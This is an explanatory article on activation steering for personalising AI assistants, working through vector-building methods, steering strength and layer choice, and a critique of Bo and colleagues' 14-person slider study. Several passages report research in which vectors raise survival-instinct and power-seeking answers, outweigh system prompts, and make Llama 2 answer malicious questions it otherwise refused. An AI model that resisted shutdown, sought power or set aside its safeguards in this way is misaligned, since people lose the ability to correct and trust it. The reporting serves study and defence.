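Even a measure that follows people's stated preferences may miss what matters to them. Bo and colleagues asked 14 people to rate their own tastes and then chat with four versions of an assistant. Measured by reference similarity, the steered assistants' answers had a correlation of 0.44 with those tastes, compared with 0.11 for the prompt-only version. Yet satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the versions. With only 14 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference, but the measure may also have detected a change that users barely noticed. Researchers could test this directly by showing each user three unlabelled answers,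 one based on her own profile, one on a stranger's and one on no profile, and asking which she would act on.

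## Making a steering vector for one preference

To steer a model towards cheap or luxurious restaurants, a developer first needs a vector that captures the difference between the two. The usual approach is to run texts from both ends of the scale through the model and compare its activations. The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Name the two poles of the preference, such as budget and luxury.
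2. Collect texts that suit each pole but are otherwise alike.
3. Run the texts through the model and record its activations.
4. Compute the direction that leads from the budget activations to the luxury ones.
5. Choose the layer or layers where the software will add the vector.
6. Choose a steering strength.
7. Check the answers to new questions.

### The arithmetic

A real activation vector has thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose two luxury texts give activations of (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and two budget texts give (0, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 2). The averages are (2, 1, 0) for luxury and (0, 1, 2) for budget, so the steering vector is

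(2, 1, 0) − (0, 1, 2) = (2, 0, −2).

While the model writes, the software multiplies this vector by the steering strength and adds it to the residual stream:

new activations = old activations + strength × vector.

If the old activations are (1, 1, 1) and the strength is 0.5, the new ones are (2, 1, 0), the luxury average. A strength of −0.5 gives (0, 1, 2), the budget average. The second number doesn't change because it had the same average in both sets of texts. If that number indicated that a text was about restaurants, for example, steering wouldn't change the topic.

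A strength of 3 would give (7, 1, −5), which is far from anything in the example texts. The later layers would receive numbers unlike those they processed in training, and the answer could turn into gibberish. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that rescaling the new activations to their original length was important in its experiments. Here (1, 1, 1) has a length of 1.73 and (2, 1, 0) has a length of 2.24, so rescaling turns (2, 1, 0) into (1.55, 0.77, 0).

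Steering strength has no standard unit. A vector of (4, 0, −4) at a strength of 0.25 has the same effect as (2, 0, −2) at 0.5, so a strength of 30 in one study may have a weaker effect than a strength of 2 in another.

### Choosing the poles and the texts

Bo and colleagues made vectors for five preferences: cost (budget to luxury), ambiance (touristy to hipster), age (children to adults), time of day (evening to morning) and cuisine (Asian to American). Someone who loves Mexican food has no obvious place on the cuisine scale, which is a drawback of using two poles. A scale can also run in one direction, such as from neutral to liking seafood, if the software doesn't allow negative strengths.

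GPT-4o wrote 50 to 80 example texts for each pole. Most were one-sentence suggestions, such as a rooftop bar for adults or a science museum for children. Lists of adjectives like "cheap" and "affordable" were in an unsuitable format for guiding answers, and Yelp reviews were too noisy.

Any consistent difference between the two sets can end up in the vector, including differences the developer didn't intend. Bo and colleagues published eight of their examples for adults. Five involve drinks and a sixth is a cigar lounge. A vector made from texts like these may push answers towards alcohol as well as towards places without children, which wouldn't help someone trying to drink less. Adding chess clubs and evening lectures to the adult set would reduce this problem.

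### Subtracting averages

The calculation above uses the difference of means, the simplest way to find a direction. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, applied it to pairs of texts that differ by a single letter. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter that matches the target behaviour and the other ends with the alternative letter. The researchers recorded the activations at the answer letter, subtracted one set from the other, and averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs.

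For the cost preference, a question might offer a restaurant with a tasting menu as A and a diner as B. The developer should swap the letters in about half the questions, because otherwise the vector will partly represent the difference between the letters.

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours relevant to AI safety, including a survival instinct. On Llama 2 13B, the average probability of the answer that showed a survival instinct was 0.35 without steering, 0.63 at a steering strength of 1 and 0.28 at −1. Sycophancy barely changed, and a strength of 1 lowered it from 0.63 to 0.60. Making a vector took under five minutes on one graphics card.

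Persona vectors also use the difference of means, but the activations come from complete answers instead of a single letter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models with human preferences, points out that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Subbiah and colleagues used it to make their 36 vectors for writing style:

1. A strong model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote instructions that ask for the trait, instructions that ask the model to avoid it, and questions on unrelated subjects, such as what makes a good cup of coffee.
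2. The model they wanted to steer answered the questions under both kinds of instruction. It had to write the answers itself because the method needs its own activations.
3. An LLM judge scored each answer for the trait from 0 to 100. They kept answers above 50 for the positive set and below 50 for the negative set.
4. They averaged the activations over every token of every remaining answer in each set, then subtracted the negative average from the positive one.

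They began with 5,000 answers for each preference. Asking the same questions under both instructions helped cancel out the subject matter, and the judge removed answers that didn't follow their instruction.

### Using a classifier

A logistic probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a set of activations came from a luxury text or a budget one. Its formula is

P(luxury) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))),

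where *h* is the activation vector, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number in *w* by the matching number in *h* and adding up the results. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the classifier labels the texts as accurately as possible, and *w* then becomes the steering vector.

A probe can give a different direction from the difference of means. In the three-number example, the first and third numbers each differ by 2 between the averages, so they count equally in the steering vector. But if the first number varied a lot from text to text and the third hardly varied, a probe would give the third more weight because it is a more reliable sign of luxury.

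But a direction that reliably detects luxury may have little influence on what the model writes. von Rütte and colleagues tested probes, the difference of means and principal component analysis, which here finds the direction in which pairs of texts differ most. They used four models of about 7 billion parameters and concepts such as truthfulness, humour and creativity. Probes were best at detecting the concepts. The researchers scored steering by how much it changed the answers, with a penalty for lost fluency. On average, the difference of means scored best for three of the four models and probes for the other. Truthfulness was the only concept for which better detection clearly went with better steering.

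Their "appropriateness" vector was meant to represent helping with harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. A probe on Llama 2 Chat could recognise this behaviour about 90% of the time, but steering with the vector mostly made the models more or less likely to comply with every request, harmful or not. A luxury vector could similarly make a model more formal without improving its recommendations.

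Bo and colleagues also tried all three methods and chose probes for all five of their models. No method is reliably the best, so a developer should compare at least the difference of means and a probe, which take the least compute, on the model she plans to use.

### Training the vector on pairs of answers

In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that activations from a prompted answer may not represent what the model would actually write. In one example, the question was whether to secretly keep some buried gold. They appended the letter for the greedy answer and added a wealth-seeking vector made with Panickssery and colleagues' method. The model still went on to recommend honesty, so its activations at that letter were probably a poor guide to greedy behaviour.

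Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), trains the vector directly on its effect. It needs questions with two complete answers each, one for each pole:

1. Start with a vector *v* of zeros and keep the model's weights fixed.
2. Take a batch of questions and randomly set *d* to 1 or −1.
3. Add *d* × *v* to the activations at one layer, and measure how much this changes the log probability of each answer.
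4. Adjust *v* to reduce the loss, and repeat.

For a question with a luxury answer and a budget answer, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(*d* × β × (change for luxury answer − change for budget answer)),

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)), and β controls how far the steered model may depart from the original. Suppose *d* is 1 and β is 0.1, and the vector raises the log probability of the luxury answer by 3 and lowers that of the budget answer by 2. The loss is then −ln σ(0.5), or about 0.47, compared with 0.69 for a vector of zeros. When *d* is −1, the software subtracts the vector, and the loss falls if the budget answer becomes more likely. The same vector therefore learns to work in both directions.

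BiPO produced a wider range of behaviour than either of two methods based on averages. On a scale from 1 to 4, GPT-4 rated Llama 2 7B's answers 1.67 for power-seeking without steering, 2.38 at a strength of 1 and 1.20 at −1. But behaviour didn't change evenly with strength. When asked whether it would like to be President of the United States, the model declined without steering, was noncommittal at a strength of 1 and gave an enthusiastic yes at 2. It also declined at −1, and more emphatically at −2. A user who moved a slider one notch at a time might see little change and then a sudden jump.

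A more powerful vector can also do more harm. Cao and colleagues trained one to make Llama 2 answer malicious questions, and the model answered 73% of them with the vector and none without it. Vectors from the two averaging methods had no effect. A company that lets customers supply their own vectors should therefore check what else those vectors do.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) suggests that BiPO may fail to produce drastic changes, because its training favours staying close to the original model. This matters little for soft preferences, which rarely need a drastic change. The paper also cites evidence that BiPO works less well on models of the size companies deploy. However, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes training BiPO vectors for versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion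 parameters, so researchers do use it on fairly large models.

BiPO takes more computation than subtracting averages because it has to train the vector. But an assistant that asks users to choose between two answers already collects the kind of pairs BiPO needs.

### Confident directions

Averaging has another weakness, which is that unclear examples count as much as clear ones. Song, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Effectively Steer LLM To Follow Preference via Building Confident Directions*, propose a method called CONFST that leaves out the unclear ones:

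1. Collect texts for several users or preferences, and split them into two parts.
2. Train a logistic classifier on the first part to estimate which user or preference a set of activations belongs to.
3. Run the classifier on short stretches of text from the second part.
4. Keep the activations that the classifier assigns to the target with a probability above a threshold, and average them to get the vector.

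Suppose four stretches of text have activations of (4, 1, 0), (2, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 2), and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.55 and 0.30 of expressing luxury. The average of all four is (1.75, 1, 0.75). A threshold of 0.8 keeps only the first two, and their average, (3, 1, 0), is a clearer signal of luxury.

But CONFST doesn't subtract the opposite pole, so the 1 in the middle stays in the vector. That number is the same in all four stretches and is unrelated to luxury. A negative strength would also subtract it, and wouldn't necessarily steer towards budget.

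Song and colleagues claim that CONFST has three advantages over earlier methods. First, it can handle more than two preferences. This mostly means picking one target from several candidates, although they also combined pairs such as helpfulness and brevity. Second, the user doesn't have to give an explicit instruction, which is also true of most methods that learn from examples. Third, the developer doesn't have to search for the best layer, because the method uses a fixed early one. But they used the first layer in some tests and the second in others, even with the same Mistral model, so there was still a small choice to make.

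The experiments compared CONFST with ordinary averages by steering short texts towards a news topic or an emotion. For every target, CONFST was more successful with at least one of the four thresholds tried, but picking the best threshold after seeing the results gives it an advantage. A higher threshold sometimes made it worse, as with sports, anger and fear, probably because too few examples remained. The method is meant for users' histories, but these tests used labelled datasets instead. Dropping unclear examples is sensible and easy to add to other methods, but these results don't show how much it would help with a real user.

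### Choosing layers and a strength

Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer by adding the vector there at strengths of 1 and −1. The effect was largest around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* also reports that middle layers worked best. Its explanation is that early layers process basic features of the text, while late layers are close to producing the final output.

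Another option is to steer many layers at once. Von Rütte's group ranked the layers by how accurately a probe could detect the concept in each, then steered the best 8, 16, 24 or 32. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so the changes add up, and a strength that works for steering one layer may be far too high for steering 24 layers.

Subbiah and colleagues searched for a steering strength by trying whole numbers from 1 to 5 at layers 16 and 20. They chose the combination with the highest trait expression among those with an average coherence of at least 75, then tried steps of 0.1 on either side of its strength. Each test in the first round used only five questions, so the chosen setting needs another test on new ones.

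These new questions should also reveal side effects. If a luxury vector makes the model recommend closed restaurants or call the user "esteemed guest", the developer needs to revise the texts or lower the strength, even if the answers express luxury well.

### Five models and five preferences

Bo and colleagues tested whether such vectors work for everyday preferences. They used the logistic-probe vectors described above to steer five small open models, at strengths from −30 to 30. The models answered 30 real users' questions about topics such as restaurants, travel, recipes and gifts, and answers were limited to 100 tokens. They scored the answers by reference similarity, which compares each answer with Yelp reviews from the two poles.

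For all five models, answers moved further towards a pole as the strength increased in that direction. People wrote the Yelp reviews and GPT-4o wrote the texts used to make the vectors, so the result can't come just from copying GPT-4o's phrasing. But both sources are mostly about restaurants and outings, so it's unclear how well the vectors would work for other subjects.

Each model had a functional range, meaning the strengths at which the text changed as intended and stayed coherent:

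| Model | Parameters | Layers steered | Functional range |
|---|---|---|---|
| stablelm-2-1.6b-chat | 1.6 billion | 16 | −10 to 10 |
| gemma-2-2b-it | 2 billion | 16 | −30 to 30 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 7 billion | 24 | −30 to 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | 24 | −10 to 10 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 9 billion | 32 | −30 to 30 |

Size doesn't predict the range, since Mistral and Qwen both have 7 billion parameters but Mistral's range is three times as wide. The ranges are approximate, and there is one per model rather than one per preference. For three of the models, 30 was also the highest strength tested, so their true ranges may be wider. But a test that stops at 100 tokens can't detect an answer that becomes incoherent later, so long answers may need lower strengths.

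A strength of 0 means no steering, but the models' unsteered suggestions weren't neutral. They were already close to the touristy end for ambiance and the adult end for age. A parent who leaves the age setting at 0 may therefore get suggestions for adults.

### The perplexity-normalised effect

Bo and colleagues found the functional ranges with the perplexity-normalised effect, which they adapted from von Rütte's group. At a strength of *d*, it is

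(effect at *d* − effect at 0) / (perplexity at *d* / perplexity at 0).

The top of the fraction is how far steering has moved the answers along the scale. The bottom is how many times higher the perplexity has become, as a sign of damage to the text. Suppose answers score 0.02 for luxury without steering and the perplexity is 8. Two strengths might then give:

| Strength | Luxury score | Perplexity | Perplexity-normalised effect |
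|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 10 | 0.12 / 1.25 = 0.096 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 32 | 0.16 / 4 = 0.040 |

The answers at a strength of 30 look more luxurious, but the measure is less than half as high because the perplexity has quadrupled.

Von Rütte's group explain why this tends to happen. They model the effect as levelling off once nearly every answer shows the trait, while the logarithm of perplexity grows with the square of the strength, so past a certain point more strength mostly adds damage. If a strength of 10 raises perplexity by 10%, a strength of 20 raises it by 46% and a strength of 30 by 136%.

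They also measured perplexity on a fixed set of 128 good conversations instead of on the steered model's own answers, which avoids rewarding a model for repeating one phrase. The result still depends on how the developer chooses to weigh the two parts, and dividing by perplexity may not match what readers will tolerate.

### "I want to treat myself!"

A steering vector stays on while the user types, so the assistant has to combine her lasting preference with her current request. Bo and colleagues give the example of a low-income user who writes, "I want to treat myself!" and gets suggestions for Michelin-starred restaurants. With a budget vector, her request should move the answer towards the top of her own price range.

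Suppose answers are scored from −100 for the cheapest to 100 for the most luxurious. If steering puts her usual answers at −60 and her request adds 40, the answer is at −20, perhaps a good neighbourhood bistro. The same request would move a wealthier user's answers from 50 to 90. Bo and colleagues describe a prompt's effect as this kind of offset, although the effect isn't always this regular.

They tested it by adding sentences about the user's preference to the 30 questions. The examples they published for one question, about supplies for a family camping trip, show how the tents changed:

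| Steering on cost | No added preference | Prompt towards luxury | Prompt towards budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A tent large enough for the family | A spacious, high-quality tent with several rooms | An affordable dome tent for four |
| Luxury (strength 20) | A four-season, safari-style tent | "The most exquisite and indulgent" supplies | A dome tent for four with a canopy for stargazing |
| Budget (strength −20) | Dome, backpacking or family tents | Tents from simple pop-ups to complex backpacking models | Used tents, or tents borrowed from friends |

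In the luxury row, steering works as intended. When the user asks for something cheaper, the model steered towards luxury suggests an ordinary dome tent with one pleasant extra. But steering also makes the assistant sound like a hotel concierge, which someone who wants a better tent may not want.

The budget row is less convincing. Bo and colleagues say that the budget user who asks for luxury gets affordable suggestions that are reasonable for her, but her list is much the same as the one without any request, so she would hardly notice that her request had any effect. These are single answers, and others may have been better.

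The statistical results also suggest that a prompt can have little effect on a model's answers. Adding a prompt about cost significantly changed the answers of only one of the five models, gemma-2-9b-it. The test used only 30 questions, so it may have missed smaller effects in the other four. The results also varied by preference, and prompts about the time of day had a large effect. Bo and colleagues chose gemma-2-9b-it for their later study with 14 people because it responded to both prompts and steering.

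On the other four models, a user who wants to overrule the steering can't count on "somewhere expensive tonight, please" to change the price level. She may have to change the steering strength or turn the steering off, which she can do only if the app tells her it is on and gives her a control.

In Panickssery and colleagues' experiments, too, steering clearly outweighed written instructions. They used a system prompt, a standing instruction that applies to the whole conversation, to ask Llama 2 13B for the opposite of each behaviour, and then steered towards the behaviour at a strength of 1. For six of the seven behaviours, the score ended up higher than with no prompt and no steering. For survival instinct, the prompt alone lowered the score from 0.35 to 0.26, but adding the vector raised it to 0.54. However, these were instructions from a developer rather than requests from a user, and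 the model is old.

Some users may want their steering to resist a passing impulse. A man who has chosen to see fewer wine bars, for example, should be able to choose that resistance, and it shouldn't depend on which model the developer picked. A spending limit still needs a separate check, so if the woman who wants to treat herself has only thirty dollars, the assistant has to look at the menu prices.

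## Letting the user set the steering strength

Steering strength is a single number, so an app can let the user set it, infer it from her choices, or adjust it as she talks. Bo and colleagues built a chatbot for each option and called them SELECT, CALIBRATE and LEARN. The designs differ in how much the user controls the setting (agency) and how readily it changes during a conversation (fluidity).

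All three ran on gemma-2-9b-it with the steering vectors described earlier. Users saw a scale from −100 to 100, which the software converted to the model's functional range of −30 to 30. For cost, −100 is the strongest steering towards budget and 100 is the strongest towards luxury. If the conversion is linear, a setting of 50 means a steering strength of 15.

### SELECT, CALIBRATE and LEARN

SELECT puts a slider under the chat. The user can drag it at any time, and the new setting takes effect immediately. This gives her full control, but she has to guess what a setting of 40 means on a scale from touristy to hipster.

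CALIBRATE spares her the numbers. Before the conversation starts, it shows her two answers to the same question, written at very different strengths, and asks which she prefers and by how much. It then moves the strength of the less preferred answer towards the other one and shows her a new pair. After two or three choices it takes the average of the two strengths and keeps that setting for the whole conversation. For example:

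| | Strength of answer A | Strength of answer B | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | −60 | 60 | Slightly B |
| Second pair | 0 | 60 | Slightly A |
| End | 0 | 30 | Setting: (0 + 30) / 2 = 15 |

Each slight preference halves the gap, so the method narrows the range quickly, but it can't recover from a mistake. If she picked B in the first pair only because it mentioned a better café, no later choice can bring the setting below 0. Bo and colleagues chose simple rules because the study was short, and they mention Bayesian inference as a more sophisticated option. A Bayesian version could treat each choice as uncertain evidence and let later choices correct earlier ones.

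LEARN has no visible control. After each message from the user, it updates its estimate of her preference:

new setting = old setting + step size × dissatisfaction × direction.

A small classifier estimates the probability that the message is negative, neutral or positive in tone, and the software calculates

dissatisfaction = 0.75 × P(negative) + 0.25 × P(neutral).

The direction is 1 or −1, depending on whether the message is closer in meaning to a phrase such as "I want more luxury" or to one such as "I want lower cost".

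Suppose a user writes, "I don't like these gift options, I'm looking for something more affordable." The classifier might give probabilities of 0.80 for negative, 0.16 for neutral and 0.04 for positive. Dissatisfaction is then 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.64, and the direction is −1. Bo and colleagues don't state the step size, but if it were 50, the setting would drop by 32 points. A chatbot that started at 0 would move to −32 and tell the user that it had settled on 32% budget.

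When the user is happy, dissatisfaction is close to zero and the setting stays where it is. But the formula also produces a smaller shift when a user asks for a change politely. "Could you show me some affordable ones, please?" might score 0.04 for negative and 0.80 for neutral, which gives a dissatisfaction of 0.23 and a shift of about 12 points, even though this user may want cheaper gifts just as much as the first user.

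Neutral questions cause another problem, because the direction has to be 1 or −1 even when the message has nothing to do with price. "Does it come in silver?" could get a score of 1, meaning neutral, and still move the setting by 12.5 points in either direction. Four such questions in a row could move it by 50 points.

An earlier draft of the paper tests LEARN on simulated users. GPT-4o-mini played someone who wanted either 100% luxury or 100% budget and gave feedback for 12 rounds. The setting moved towards the hidden preference, and for some of the smaller models, the answers fit that preference significantly better than they did without steering. This wasn't the case for gemma-2-9b-it, the model Bo and colleagues then used with real people, probably because it already responded to the complaints in the conversation. Because the simulated users only wanted extremes, the test couldn't show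 whether LEARN stops in the right place for someone with a moderate preference.

### The study with 14 people

Bo and colleagues recruited 14 people from the US and Canada, half of whom used language models every day. It was a within-subjects study, meaning that every participant tried every version. The fourth version was a baseline with no steering, which people could influence only by typing. Each person did a different task with each version:

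- choosing a present for a friend who likes jewellery (budget to luxury);
- planning a holiday in Paris (touristy to hipster);
- finding date-night restaurants in San Francisco (Asian to American);
- picking recipes to cook in advance (children to adults).

Before the tasks, participants rated their preference on each scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted these ratings to the −100 to 100 range. Every conversation began with the same prewritten question. Participants could then ask for whatever they liked until they were satisfied or five minutes had passed.

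The researchers scored the chatbots' answers by their similarity to Yelp reviews, as in their earlier tests. They also checked whether each setting had the same sign as the participant's rating, and how far apart the two were. For SELECT they used the participant's first slider position, and for LEARN the setting at the end of the conversation.

| | Correlation of answers with stated preference | Setting on the correct side | Average error of the setting |
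|---|---|---|---|
| SELECT | 0.46 | 86% | 27.8 points |
| CALIBRATE | 0.59 | 86% | 41.4 points |
| LEARN | 0.26 | 57% | 50.1 points |
| Prompting only | 0.11 | – | – |

The 86% and 57% represent 12 and 8 of the 14 people. Guessing by coin toss would get 8 or more right about 40% of the time, so there is little sign that LEARN inferred people's preferences. Its average error is also unimpressive, since leaving every setting at 0 would give an average error of about 56 points if people's ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 10.

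SELECT was on the wrong side for two people, which is odd because they set the slider themselves. Many participants changed their minds during the tasks, so the slider setting may have been right and the earlier rating out of date. The rating scale also has no midpoint, so someone with no preference had to choose 5 or 6, which converts to about −11 or 11. A tiny movement of the slider could then count as disagreement.

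Afterwards, participants rated each version on a seven-point scale. The versions didn't differ significantly in satisfaction, perceived control or likelihood of using the chatbot again. They did differ significantly in perceived persistence, which is how well people expected the chatbot to remember their preferences in future. Participants used each version only once, so these ratings reflect their expectations rather than what the chatbots did.

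### Did steering cause the better fit?

CALIBRATE's answers fit people's preferences best, but its steering may not be the reason. If it were, higher settings should have produced answers closer to the positive end of the scale, but the correlation between setting and answer was only 0.04. In the earlier draft, the correlation was 0.54 for SELECT and 0.40 for LEARN.

One participant's calibration ended at −75, a strong preference for cheap gifts. If the pairs started at −100 and 100, two slight preferences for the cheaper answer would be enough to produce that number. But he then asked for diamond studs and "reputable or designer options". His conversation suggests that when users correct a chatbot like this, its answers can end up matching their preferences despite a bad setting.

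Corrections alone can't explain why CALIBRATE did better than prompting, though, because people could correct the prompt-only chatbot too. Perhaps seeing a cheap answer next to a luxurious one helped people work out what they wanted and ask for it more clearly. In that case, the calibration questions would help even without a steering vector. Researchers could test this by keeping the questions and turning the steering off.

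Users' messages also make the result for SELECT harder to interpret. Someone who drags the slider towards luxury may type "something special" as well, and the correlation of 0.54 includes the effect of both. Bo and colleagues' tests on fixed questions are better evidence that the vectors change answers, because nobody was typing corrections.

The earlier draft reports p < 0.001 for SELECT's correlation of 0.46 with stated preferences, where p is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the two were unrelated. With 14 independent data points, this correlation gives a p-value of about 0.10, and getting below 0.001 takes about 48 points. The analysis must have counted the chatbot's individual messages as if they were separate people, and the draft confirms that each point is one message.

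Messages from the same conversation share a user, a task and a stated preference, so five of them provide much less evidence than messages from five people would. With 14 points, CALIBRATE's correlation of 0.59 would still be significant, with a p-value of about 0.03. But the gap between 0.59 and prompting's 0.11 would have a p-value of about 0.2 in a simple test that treats the two as separate groups. These calculations may understate the evidence, because averaging the messages in each conversation would remove some noise and could strengthen the correlations. A statistical model that allows for several messages per person would be fairer.

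The results also changed between versions of the paper. The draft gives correlations of 0.14 for LEARN and 0.03 for prompting. It also reports significantly higher satisfaction with CALIBRATE than with prompting, which the published paper doesn't. According to the draft, everyone used the prompt-only version first, but the published paper describes the order as random. If the draft is right, people had more practice when they used the steered versions.

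Bo and colleagues acknowledge that prompting alone was a "relatively weak baseline". The prompt-only chatbot started with no information about the user, while SELECT started with a number the user had chosen and CALIBRATE with the results of two or three choices. The better fit could come from this information rather than from steering. A fairer baseline would keep the slider but turn its position into a sentence in the prompt, such as "This user likes fairly expensive gifts." If its answers fit just as well, the slider would be useful but the steering vector would be unnecessary.

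**Choosing favourites afterwards.** Although the average ratings were similar, Bo and colleagues argue that people preferred steering once individual tastes are taken into account. They defined each person's favourite as the version that person was most likely to use again. Six people favoured SELECT, five LEARN and three CALIBRATE. In the draft, they report that people rated these favourites significantly higher than prompting on all four questions.

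This comparison favours steering because it uses the highest of three ratings for steering but only one rating for prompting. Suppose all four versions were equally good and each person's ratings varied randomly, with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the three steering ratings would then average about 0.85 points above the prompt-only rating. With 14 people, that difference would often be statistically significant.

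The votes may be better evidence. If the prompt-only version was also an option and all four versions were equally appealing, there is about a 2% chance that none of the 14 people would pick it. But a new slider is also more interesting than a plain chat window at first, which could have affected the votes. The evidence would be stronger if people could choose a version to use for a month and most of them left the steering on.

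### What participants wanted from the controls

The interviews help explain why no version won. Some people liked SELECT because they could see the answers change immediately. One participant used the slider for price, so that she didn't have to repeat the same request, and typed everything else. Another objected that she and the chatbot might understand a word such as "hipster" differently, and thought it made more sense for the chatbot to ask questions.

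CALIBRATE asks questions, and one person compared it to an eye test, where the optician keeps asking which lens is better. Others found the set-up tedious. One said it felt like "doubling my effort", and another disliked being unable to change the setting afterwards. Both complaints would matter less in an assistant that people used every day, especially if they could run the calibration again.

People who liked LEARN said it felt natural, although it was the least accurate. They were divided about seeing its estimate. One liked watching the model adjust, one felt judged when it guessed wrong, and one ignored the percentage because it was too much information. Several wanted to edit what the chatbot had learned, which LEARN didn't allow.

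Participants also disagreed about how long a setting should last. One said the prompt-only version was like talking to a barista she had never met. Another didn't want something he had asked for a month ago to affect today's conversation. A slider that keeps its last position suits the first person but not the second, so an app could let users choose between "for this chat" and "from now on".

### Tone settings in ChatGPT and Alexa+

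Commercial assistants already have simpler versions of these controls. ChatGPT users can choose a base style, such as Professional, Friendly, Efficient or Cynical. Since December 2025, they have also been able to set warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists to more, less or default, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

They mostly change how an answer sounds or looks, whereas Bo and colleagues' sliders change what it recommends. A user can ask for fewer emojis, but she has no setting for cheaper restaurants and must put that preference in her instructions or rely on the assistant's memory. Three positions are also much coarser than a scale from −100 to 100, though this may not matter much, because few people could say whether they wanted warmth set to 35 or 40.

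OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes the intended effect of each setting. Less warmth, for example, should make the tone more neutral but keep the answer just as long and complete. The page gives sample answers but no measurements of how well the settings do this. Developers who use steering vectors face the same problem of changing one trait without changing others.

OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* explains that a style shouldn't carry over into things the user asks ChatGPT to produce, such as code or an email. A user who has chosen Friendly and asks for a program to calculate shipping costs should get ordinary code. Saved memories and instructions in the conversation can also override the style. An app with activation steering would need extra software to turn the steering vector off while the model writes code, and typed instructions might not override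 the vector.

Amazon builds the personality styles for its Alexa+ assistant from five scales: concise to verbose, reserved to enthusiastic, professional to casual, diplomatic to blunt, and subtle wit to open sarcasm. The Brief style is concise, casual and direct, with little humour. Presets like this are quick to choose, but someone who wants short answers in formal language and picks Brief also gets the casual tone. A separate slider for each scale would let her combine the two, but she would have to make five choices instead of one.

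Like LEARN, OpenAI's Writing Style feature works out the setting for the user. OpenAI announced it on 8 September 2026 (Mynavi News, *ChatGPT Work、GmailやSlackから「自分らしい文章」を学習する新機能*, 2026). When it drafts text for a user, it imitates the favourite phrases, sign-offs and capitalisation it finds in her emails, messages and files. It can start from years of her writing, whereas LEARN needs a complaint from her first.

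### When one user's setting affects everyone

OpenAI has used both prompts and training to create ChatGPT's styles. The former Nerdy style had its own system prompt, part of which appears in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. OpenAI also trained its models for the style. This training accidentally rewarded metaphors about goblins and other creatures, as OpenAI explains in *Where the goblins came from*.

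The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the other styles. The habit then spread to other styles through further training, and OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in March 2026.

Goblins are harmless, but the same thing could happen with a flattering style. Training changes weights that all users share, so one group's preference can affect people who never asked for it. Activation steering has an advantage here because the software adds the vector only when writing for a user who has turned steering on. Her setting doesn't change the weights, though it could still affect other users if the company later trained a model on her steered conversations.

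Settings can also stop working when the company changes its product. In late 2026, OpenAI began testing a merger of ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes with a small group of subscribers. TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* quotes one user's complaint about the test in its title. A few complaints don't show how common the problem was, but steering settings would be vulnerable to the same kind of change, because the developer has to make a new vector for each new model and find its functional range again. A saved setting of "30% budget" could then produce noticeably different restaurant recommendations. CALIBRATE has an advantage here, because the app could ask the user to choose between a few new pairs.

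### Dashboards that show what the model assumes

LEARN shows the user the steering strength the software is applying. It doesn't show what the model has inferred about her, such as her age, and those inferences may affect the answers even with steering turned off.

TalkTuner, a research prototype from *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), displays some of these assumptions, using probes to read them from the activations of Llama 2 Chat. For example, the dashboard might show an 88% probability that the model is treating the user as an older adult. To change this assumption, the software steers the model with a vector from a separate probe. The probe that reads the assumption was the most accurate at recognising older adults, but adding its weights pushed the activations outside their normal range.

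A dashboard like this could help the 70-year-old who asks about phones and gets only ones with large buttons. She could see that the model had guessed her age, change the guess and ask again. The new answer would also show her whether the guess had narrowed the choice. But the dashboard's number is a probe's estimate of what the model represents, and the probe can be wrong, so a user who sees "88% older adult" may believe it more than she should.

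*Neural Transparency* (2025) instead uses activations to predict how a chatbot will behave before anyone talks to it. The user writes a system prompt for her own chatbot, and the interface shows how strongly the model's activations point towards traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. In an online study, people who designed chatbots misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse.

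If people can't predict what their own written instructions will do, they probably can't predict what a slider setting like "40% hipster" will do either. An app could help by showing a sample answer that changes as the user moves the slider, so that she can compare the recommended restaurants instead of the numbers.

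## Deriving a steering vector from one person's data

A slider only helps with preferences that the developer thought of. Bo and colleagues' scales, such as budget to luxury, don't cover a user's liking for colons in headlines or her dislike of interruptions while she cooks. A developer can instead compute a steering vector from the user's own texts, answers or complaints. Nobody has to name the preference first, which helps with tastes that people can't put into words.

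The resulting vector has no label, though. An app can explain that a negative strength on the cost scale means cheaper restaurants, but nobody would choose the opposite of one person's writing style as a setting. There is also much less data, since a new user may have six emails, whereas Bo and colleagues had 50 to 80 texts for each pole. Each text adds random noise to the vector, and averaging divides that noise only by the square root of the number of texts. If the noise from one text has a size of 10, averaging 4 texts leaves 5 and averaging 100 leaves 1.

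### StyleVector

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, compare what a user wrote with what a generic model would have written in her place. Their method, StyleVector, works like this for someone who writes headlines:

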